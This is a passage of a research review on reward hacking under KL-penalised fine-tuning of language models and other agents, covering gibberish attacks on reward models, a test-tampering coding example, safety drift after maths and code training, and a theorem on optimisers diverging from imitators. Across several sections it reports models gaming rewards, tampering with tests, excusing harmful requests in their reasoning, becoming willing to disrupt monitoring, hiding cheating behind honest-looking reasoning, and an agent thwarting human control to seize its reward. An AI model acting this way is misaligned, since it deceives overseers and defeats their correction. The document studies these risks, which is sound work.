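The good case depends on the reward's error being independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues think this fails in practice. In their example, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is exact except for mediocre replies, those with utility between −1 and 1. Rewards for mediocre replies have a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Every tail is light, and the reward is right on average at every level of quality. Yet a large error is much more likely than an equally large utility, so the replies with the highest rewards are nearly all mediocre, and their average utility falls back to zero.

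### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The rewards were close to normally distributed, except for Starling's on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that output the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is consistent with light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

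A stronger search has since found much higher rewards. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to attack the reward model ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average and random tokens −3.4. The gibberish that the attack discovered scored 43.8, and every one of 800 samples beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A KL penalty might have prevented this, but they did not use one. At β = 0.05, a lead of 26 points would outweigh the penalty even if the reference policy gave the gibberish a probability up to about e^526 times smaller than the GPT-5 answer's, a difference of about a quarter of a nat per token over 2,048 tokens. The difference for gibberish is usually larger than that, although repetitive fragments become likely once the repetition has begun.

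Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did add a penalty in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. In one experiment they made a reward model's tail heavier by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and restoring the sign, which leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. Under a KL penalty, true quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. When they penalised a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more instead, true quality levelled off. An adapted version of the gibberish attack gave a similar contrast. Part of the difference may be because the Rényi penalty was stronger, since they used the same penalty weight (β = 1) throughout and a policy's Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than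 its KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues still expect heavy-tailed errors in future rewards, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. Their example is an agent that trades stocks for profit. Clipping its reward to a fixed range would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses. Many current rewards for mathematics and programming are already bounded, since a program marks each answer right or wrong. The theorem does not apply to these rewards, and at a tiny KL, optimisation can hardly raise even the flawed reward. But the one-in-a-billion exploit also has a bounded reward, and a KL of 6 nats is enough to make it common.

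### Total variation and a fixed KL budget

A limit on total variation distance concentrates change even more than a KL penalty does. Even with a trustworthy reference, the best policy within such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed objective.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. Suppose the best permitted policy raised the probability of some non-optimal action. We can then move a small amount of probability from a trajectory that starts with this action to one that starts with an optimal action. The removal brings the policy closer to the reference by at least as much as the addition can move it away, so the new policy is still within the limit. It also scores higher, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy was the best.

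Suppose a coding assistant's reference policy writes a sound fix 99% of the time and a clumsy one 1% of the time, but tampers with the tests once in a million tasks. The flawed reward gives 0.9 to the sound fix, 0.8 to the clumsy one and 1 to tampering. With a total variation limit of 0.05, the highest-reward policy tampers 5% of the time, writes sound fixes 95% of the time and never writes clumsy ones. A KL limit of 0.05 nats would keep tampering below 0.65%, which is much better but still thousands of times the original rate.

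Cohen and colleagues also tested how a trained agent uses a KL budget. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and a sentiment model rewarded it for positive replies from the student. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent's design capped its total KL at 10 or 20 nats per conversation, so it could not exceed the limit by accepting a penalty. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent learned to bring about mutual silence. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added almost no KL, because the reference model assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent.

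GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the reference model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Ignoring a student is not catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference model, which only imitates human text. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can lead an agent to put a small budget to bad use.

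### Measurements of true reward against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this effect in 2022. They optimised a proxy reward and tracked the "real" reward that the proxy was meant to predict. The two agreed closely on the starting model's replies. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the real reward rose at first and then fell under further optimisation, following a roughly quadratic curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation at higher KL in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

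In a newer test, true reward stopped rising but did not collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with β = 0.005. Small reward models supplied the training reward, and two larger ones supplied the "gold" reward that stood for true quality. The next table gives the share of the gain in training reward that was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

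| Policy | Reward model used in training | Unconfirmed share at 4 nats | Unconfirmed share after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 17% | 66% |

The negative figure means that the gold reward improved more than the training reward. Staying close to the starting policy helped, since every unconfirmed share was lower at 4 nats than at the end, but in one pairing almost half of the early improvement was already unconfirmed. The final policies were between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points. The event bound is useless for a one-in-a-million failure at those distances, because 13.8 nats is enough to make such a failure certain.

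Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse. In a single run with β = 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. But the flat average hid large changes in particular behaviours. The starting models invented details 83% and 95% of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. After training against the Qwen reward model, which gives higher scores to confident specifics, they did so 97% and 100% of the time. The Llama reward model gives higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

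A stronger KL penalty does not always reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on scores from a judge model, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. Programs that check answers can also be exploited when their checks are incomplete. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on flawed versions of an exact verifier and used the exact verifier to measure the true reward of every reply. In every replication, training on one flawed verifier led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one. Another flawed verifier, which was also too lenient, lowered the true reward further.

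### Early stopping and better reward models

The usual reply is that developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping early and improving the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support for stopping early. In its model, an agent with limited enough capabilities can improve on the status quo by maximising a proxy reward, even one that contains little information about what people want. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of that information.

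Early stopping also works in experiments that measure average quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when a detector signalled reward hacking, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations deteriorate. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped did involve reward hacking, but it has not been tried on real training runs yet. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold reward peaked at step 370, so the last 230 steps moved the policy further from its reference for no benefit.

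Better reward models also help. Wang and colleagues drew 64 replies from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward, which stays within 3.2 nats of that model. The unconfirmed share of the improvement was 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Using the lower of two reward models' scores was less successful. A policy trained this way beat the starting model in 61% of comparisons, against 67% for a policy trained on one score. Replacing the score with the gold reward for a random 20% of replies, and penalising those that the reward model had overrated, raised the win rate to 71%.

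Even a strong evaluator cannot correct for what its instructions leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on scores from rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). Stronger evaluators reduced reward hacking, but where the rubric omitted important kinds of failure, evaluators using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

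Both remedies are much weaker against rare failures. If training raises a failure's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the average score barely changes. Wang and colleagues evaluated 500 replies at each check, and a sample of that size has only a 5% chance of containing such a failure. The reward model's training data may not include the failure either. Wang and colleagues collected 120,000 replies to build their comparisons, which gives about an 11% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. Developers can write examples of the failures they already know about, but for the others the reward model has to extrapolate from ordinary replies.

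## The case that the reward matters more than the distance

An optimiser moves probability towards failures when the reward favours them. But suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an algebra problem and 0 for a wrong one. This reward may be unrelated to whether the model would help someone build a weapon, in which case training on it may leave that behaviour unchanged however far the policy moves. On this view, developers should worry more about how the reward relates to harm than about distance from the reference. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a theorem for this view and test it on models trained with checkable rewards for mathematics and programming.

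### The drift formula

In Cho and colleagues' model, the policy first draws a "token path", roughly the line of thought the reply will follow, and then draws the individual tokens. They assume that the path alone determines the probability g that the reply succeeds and the probability s that it is safe. Under this assumption, training can change the success and safety rates only by changing how often the policy takes each path.

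For a single prompt, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each path's reference probability by w = exp(g/β) and rescales. The new safety rate is therefore the reference average of s × w divided by the reference average of w. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so subtracting the old safety rate leaves

change in safety rate = covariance of s and w / average of w

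with both taken under the reference policy. The theorem presents this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof gives an equality.

When successful paths tend to be safer than unsuccessful ones, the covariance is positive and training makes the policy safer. The opposite happens when successful paths tend to be less safe. If every path either always succeeds or always fails, β affects the size of the change but not its direction.

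If s and g are statistically independent under the reference, then so are s and w. Their covariance is therefore zero, and the safety rate stays the same at every β, however far the policy moves from the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts and the trained policy solves it every time. The policy has then moved 13.8 nats, which is far enough for the event bound to allow a safety failure on every attempt. But if s and g are independent, its safety rate has not changed.

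### An example with a right-or-wrong reward

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's replies to a prompt get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and 1% of all replies are unsafe. The next table gives the exact optimum under three assumptions about how often unsafe replies get a reward of 1.

| β | KL (nats) | Success rate | Unsafe share if unsafe replies always succeed | Unsafe share if they succeed as often as safe ones | Unsafe share if they never succeed |
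|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 23% | 2.3% | 1% | 0.85% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 45% | 4.5% | 1% | 0.61% |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 94% | 9.4% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 2.30 | Almost 100% | 10% | 1% | Almost 0 |

The KL in each row is the same under all three assumptions, but the unsafe share in the last row ranges from almost nothing to 10%. At 2.30 nats, the event bound would allow an unsafe share of 64%.

Lowering β further does not raise the unsafe share above 10%, because a very weak penalty leaves the policy with only successful replies, and a tenth of the reference's successful replies were unsafe. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, therefore describe the optimum as a filter. Two replies with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other at every β, so for each prompt the mix of successful replies is exactly the same as the reference's.

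Training to this optimum can therefore multiply a failure's probability by at most 1 divided by the reference's success rate, a factor of 10 in the example. The limit is much looser on hard problems. If the reference succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a one-in-a-million failure that always earns the reward can rise to 1%. The earlier one-in-a-billion exploit became almost certain because nothing else earned the reward.

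The ceiling also depends on the reward having only two values. With a graded reward, lowering β keeps moving probability towards the highest scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of training on an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

Cho and colleagues prove that, without independence, the safety rate changes by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound is weak. In the example, a policy that goes from 10% success to 100% has a chi-squared divergence of 9, so the bound allows a change of 300 percentage points, although a rate can't change by more than 100. Their proof replaces the average of s² with 1, its largest possible value. Using the variance of s instead, which is at most 0.01 × 0.99 here, lowers the bound to 30 points, while the true change is at most 9.

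Independence is also hard to confirm for rare failures. If a one-in-a-million failure always earns the reward in this example, it becomes ten times as common, but the overall safety rate falls by only nine in a million, too little for a benchmark to detect.

### Real training and the exact optimum

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. Li and colleagues measured the effects of this sharing in a setting small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

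Wrong answers that the checker accepted made up 12.8% of the base model's accepted answers, averaged over problems. This share would have stayed the same at the exact optimum. Ordinary training without a penalty lowered it to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. Tripling the learning rate raised that average to about 73%.

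Li and colleagues trace the difference to the shared weights. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and when the checker rejects it, training makes it less likely. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. Training can therefore change how often a model does harm even if the reward is unrelated to harm on every prompt, because what the model learns on one prompt affects its replies to others.

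A KL penalty brought training closer to the exact optimum, but that was a disadvantage here. When the wrong answers were ones the checker accepted on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 stopped their share from falling and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers, which helps only if training would otherwise have reached a worse mix.

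### Tests on models trained for mathematics and programming

Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models at 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after further training. Six of the further-trained models were trained with reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, five on mathematics and one on programming. Two others learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. All the models answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, including 1,000 from the BeaverTails dataset, and a classifier labelled each answer harmful or not.

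The average harmful rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that training on checkable rewards can improve reasoning while maintaining safety, but their results for individual models are less reassuring. The next table combines the five collections, weighting each by its number of prompts, which reproduces the averages Cho and colleagues report.

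| Starting model | Further training | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO), mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++), mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, programming | 14.5% | 15.2% |
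| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that already gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts and so had little safety to lose. The other four models all became more harmful. Chance could explain three of these increases, but not the fourth, in which the 32B model's harmful rate on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of almost four standard errors. That model was the safest before training, and so the most like a vetted reference.

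Reinforcement learning still damaged the 32B model's safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the supervised runs used different data and taught the model far more. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 13.3% to 16.7% with reinforcement learning and to more than 53% with either supervised dataset. The reinforcement-learning run may have preserved most of the model's safety because its reward had little to do with harm, or because the training barely changed the model. Cho and colleagues do not report how far any of the trained policies moved from their references, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

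Their experiments also don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because they never varied β while holding everything else fixed. They set β to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At those values the exact optimum produces almost only successful replies, so any closeness to the base policy must have come mostly from stopping early and from the way the algorithm learns.

The theorem also has little bearing on these tests. The harmful prompts were not part of the training, and a request for help with a crime has no correct answer for a program to check. Cho and colleagues suggest giving such prompts a reward of zero, which would make the exact optimum on them equal to the reference policy. But if a run never samples these prompts, the objective does nothing to move the policy towards that optimum on them.

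### Contrary results

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a far larger loss of safety. They gave 313 harmful requests to reasoning models and to the models they were trained from. The starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models between 60% and 95%. Many of the reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, but the set also included UniReason and Nemotron models, which Yong and Bach list as trained only by reinforcement learning.

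The reasoning models could still recognise harm, and classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly. But in many of the harmful replies, the models excused the request in their reasoning on grounds that nothing in it suggested. For example, someone asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach argue that training on mathematics or code makes models more compliant in general. If so, success and harm would be linked, which the independence assumption rules out.

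Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement with Cho and colleagues. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful from the second level of a five-level scale, while the classifier in the Qwen2.5 study was told to ignore vague or very short instances. Yong and Bach also started from safer models, whose safety could fall further.

A reward can be related to harm without anyone intending it. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The objective included a KL penalty and rewarded matching the correct answer and using the right format. On harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores were within one point of their starting models' scores. But when a short instruction, or a few words placed at the start of the reply, made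 the models search before they could refuse, the trained models' search queries scored up to 70% lower for safety than those of the starting models.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A query that closely repeats the user's question is likely to find the answer, so training reinforces such queries. Earlier safety training had taught the models to search for something safer when a request was harmful, such as the legal consequences of money laundering instead of the method. The reward did not measure harm, but it reinforced a habit of repeating the question, which produces harmful searches when the request is harmful.

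Results from the OLMo 3 models fit a middle position. Latif and colleagues tested five versions that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. After training, the rate was 10.3% for the version trained on following instructions, 25.7% for programming, 35.1% for mathematics, 55.7% for general requests and 20.2% for a mixture. The mathematics version was slightly safer than the base on this benchmark but slightly less safe on AILuminate, where its rate was 39.2% and the base's was 35.4%, which is roughly what a reward unrelated to safety should produce. The wide spread across versions suggests that the choice of task matters a great deal, although the versions differ in their data as well as their rewards, and may also have moved different distances from the base.

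### Changing the reward and the penalty separately

The cleanest evidence on the reward comes from experiments that change nothing else in the training. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that safety-trained models are more confident when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. They therefore rewarded confidence and measured how often the model resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. The next table gives the share of attacks resisted.

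| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Confidence | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Lack of confidence | 72.1% | 76.3% |

The random reward is independent of safety by construction, and it left safety almost unchanged, as the zero-drift result predicts. It still changed the model, lowering Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 66.3% to 60.7%. Reversing the useful reward reversed its effect on safety.

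Shen and colleagues then varied β while using the confidence reward. The model resisted 93.6% of attacks at β = 0.01, 99.1% at 0.001 and 99.7% at 0.0001. The policy with the weakest penalty was the safest because the reward favoured refusals, while a stronger penalty kept the model closer to a less safe reference. That policy also lost several points on tests of reasoning and programming. These runs trained on safety-related prompts, so they show how distance affects safety when the reward bears directly on harm, but not when the reward is for mathematics.

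Yang and colleagues also changed the reward to repair their search models. They found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to harmful queries, and subtracted reward when a query moved the activity in that direction. Within 200 training steps, this restored the starting models' level of search safety without reducing accuracy, even though the training questions were all harmless.

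Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute varied both the reward and the strength of the KL penalty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained OLMo and GPT-OSS models on programming tasks whose tests had three known loopholes, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. The models learned to exploit the loopholes at most of these settings. In separate tests, most models became more willing to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague than in runs at β = 0.02 where the loopholes did not work. The flawed reward did damage that a KL penalty of that strength did not prevent.

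The penalty had mixed effects. Golechha and colleagues saw more of this broader misalignment without a penalty, but the average score for OLMo 7B was about the same without it (4.0% at β = 0) as with it (4.3% at β = 0.02). With the penalty, OLMo 32B more often exploited a loophole while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This would make cheating harder to catch for a developer who relies on reading that reasoning.

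Closeness did make a clear difference in one experiment by Latif and colleagues. They tried to make a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 13.8% with this reward alone, and to 9.9% when they also added an anchor, which pulled the model's weights back towards their starting values at every step. Both runs used the same reward and 30 training prompts, so the difference came from the anchor, although there was only one run of each kind. The starting model was less safe than the anchored one, so the anchor did not work by preserving the starting model's safety rate. Latif and colleagues suggest that it may have protected internal features that the model uses to recognise harm.

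Other constraints on training may work better than keeping the policy close to a reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. It argues that learned reward models are more accurate for such policies, so the aim is again to protect the accuracy of the reward. It reports less reward hacking than with a KL penalty.

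None of these experiments trained the same model at several values of β on a mathematics or programming reward without known loopholes, while tracking both its distance from the reference and its answers to harmful requests. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty when training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and found little change in performance, but did not compare safety.

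## Whether the reference policy is safe in situations it has not met

The event bound limits a fine-tuned policy's failure rate in terms of p, the reference policy's failure rate. Developers can estimate p by testing, but only for situations like the ones they test. For other situations, they tend to rely on where the reference policy came from. A language model's reference policy began as an imitation of human writing, and a robot's is often an imitation of a human operator. Developers may assume that if those people would never do a certain terrible thing, a good imitation of them wouldn't either, and that a policy close to the imitation is safe too.

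A reference policy trained by imitation may be unsafe in situations it has not met. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that imitation training covers only the states that the demonstrators visited. Small errors, such as a misaligned grasp, take the robot into other states, so a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems, an imitator can closely match the expert on the expert's own data and still make errors in use that grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

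Cohen and colleagues mainly challenge the second assumption. They argued at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025 that optimisation can exploit whatever an imitator has failed to rule out.

### Why closeness to an imitation does not give closeness to the original

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two houses are each within a kilometre of the station, they are within two kilometres of each other. KL divergence has no such property, as Cohen and colleagues show with a two-line proof. Suppose a trusted driver never drives through an amber light, an imitation of that driver does so with probability 0.005, and the fine-tuned policy is identical to the imitation. Then

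KL(trusted ‖ imitation) = −ln 0.995 = 0.005 nats, and KL(new ‖ imitation) = 0

but KL(new ‖ trusted) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what the trusted driver never does. The same construction works for any limit, however small, if we replace 0.005 with half the limit.

The gap arises because the two small divergences average over different policies. Imitation training tries to minimise KL(trusted ‖ imitation), which averages over what the trusted policy does, so it penalises the imitation very little for giving some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take. Fine-tuning then limits KL(new ‖ imitation), which averages over what the new policy does. This limit lets the new policy take those actions more often than the imitation does.

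Suppose both divergences are 0.01 nats per episode and the demonstrator never fails. The imitation may then fail in up to 1% of episodes, and the event bound allows the fine-tuned policy to fail in up to 2.7%. A developer who measures the imitation's failure rate will find these failures unless they occur only in circumstances that the tests left out. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns those circumstances.

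### Bayesian imitation and unprecedented events

The theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers many models of the demonstrator at once. Each model is a program that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Each program starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The imitator's own prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

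The prior favours short programs. A program's description length, L, is the number of bits it takes to write down, and its prior weight is 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. When the collection includes every computable model, this method is called Solomonoff induction. It is a formal version of Occam's razor, and no computer can carry it out exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that computes x.

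An event here is any set of possible histories, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened yet. One example from the paper is the first time the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House. A careful imitator has no data on what the demonstrator does in that situation, so it can rule out few actions.

### A theorem about novel situations

Suppose the imitator has watched trusted people for a long time, and an unprecedented event E now occurs. Let U be the utility function that the developers gave the agent, and let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy could reach from here, according to the imitator's own predictions about the world. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that for any target v below V*, there is a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and for which

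KL(new ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ × ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d

This is the form the proof gives. The printed statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it about twice as loose if the logarithm is natural. The constant d is the length of general-purpose code for searching through policies and updating beliefs. The third term is the complexity of a number, the product of the target and the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The search needs this number to tell when it has reached the target.

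The KL divergence covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, in the worst case over what it might observe. The bound does not depend on the length of that lifetime or on how the demonstrators behave.

The proof pairs each program s in the imitator's collection with a partner, s′, that runs s until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target v and follows it. Writing s′ takes at most Δ bits more than writing s, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large. Before E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so the data can't change the ratio of their weights. When E occurs, the partners together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. This means the reward-seeking policy gives any sequence of actions at most 2^Δ times the probability that the imitator gives it. The natural logarithm of that ratio is then at most Δ × ln 2, and so is its average.

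The theorem gives a lower bound on p, the probability in the event bound. Even if people would never pursue the flawed reward after E, their Bayesian imitator does so with probability at least 2^−Δ. An optimiser can raise that probability to one while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

Whether this is dangerous depends on U. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that maximises the sum of its future rewards and is clever enough to see that it could secure them by thwarting human control and setting the rewards itself. That utility function has a very short description. If such strategies are the only way to get close to the maximum, then any KL limit loose enough to allow near-maximal reward also allows disaster. The agent does not need to act at once. The KL over its whole life is the sum of the KL over each part, so it can imitate people,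 adding nothing to the total, until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then diverge by the full amount the limit allows.

The theorem's practical force depends on the size of Δ, which the theorem does not specify. A lifetime limit of 20 nats corresponds to 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, and a program that searches for good policies is surely longer than that. If Δ were 1,000 bits, 693 nats would be enough for the agent to pursue near-maximal reward. Fewer might also be enough, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the number needed, so it does not settle whether a lifetime limit of 20 nats is safe. Such a limit would also leave little room for useful training, since over a million actions it allows an average of only 0.00002 nats per action. Looser limits soon add up to an amount that the theorem does cover. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained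 against reward models ended up 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, and an agent allowed that much for each reply would have 693 nats after three to seven replies.

### Why more imitation data barely helps

More demonstrations bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator, but they don't necessarily make a looser KL limit safe, because the amount of data affects the bound only through K(E). K(E) increases as the history grows, because the simplest events have already happened and the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest one in the second month.

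Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event that the clock reaches step T, which is always unprecedented when it happens and is simple whenever T has a short description. For example, describing step 10^n only requires describing n. A thousandfold increase in data, from a billion steps to a trillion, takes n from 9 to 12, which adds less than one bit. Some simple milestones may come too late for any real agent to reach them, but real environments also produce many ordinary new situations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

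### The silent teacher

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real imitator, the base version of the language model Mixtral. In their experiment, an agent playing a teacher was rewarded for a student's positive sentiment and learned to say nothing.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a limit on total KL into the network. One output sets what fraction of the remaining KL the agent may use on the next token, and the program then blends the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's until the KL matches that amount. The total limit rose gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

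Both agents used most of this budget early to start a silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none. The 20-nat agent also used some of its budget on a one-time change from double to single spacing in the transcript, which left room for more turns and therefore more reward. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that change, and it brought about silence less reliably.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts.

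| Comparison | First agent judged better | First agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the chat from 256 to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halves the KL allowed per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and they were more frequent with 20 because more of the chat came after the policy switched to silence. They should have become rarer if the average KL per token determined how strange a policy looked.

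The experiment also illustrates how the triangle inequality fails. A policy that always does something people do once in 22,000 conversations is 10 nats from those people, since e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was within 10 nats of the imitation but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. However, they did not count silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, and internet text may well contain broken transcripts with many empty turns.

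This result also calls for caution because it comes from one task, one reward and seven training runs, one of which was discarded after the agent failed to learn to earn much reward. The harm was mild, and the experiment tested only part of the argument. In the theorem, the dangerous policy is easy to describe because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is easy to describe for reasons unrelated to the reward and just happened to earn a high one. The runs do support the other half of the argument, that a predictive model leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that an optimiser can find that behaviour while staying close to the model.

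Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator is probably not dangerous when it runs on its own. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be easy to tell from a person. This is compatible with the risk described above, because a probability of 2^−1000 is negligible when sampling from the imitator directly and matters only when an optimiser has a reason to look for it.

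### Taking the lowest probability and asking for help

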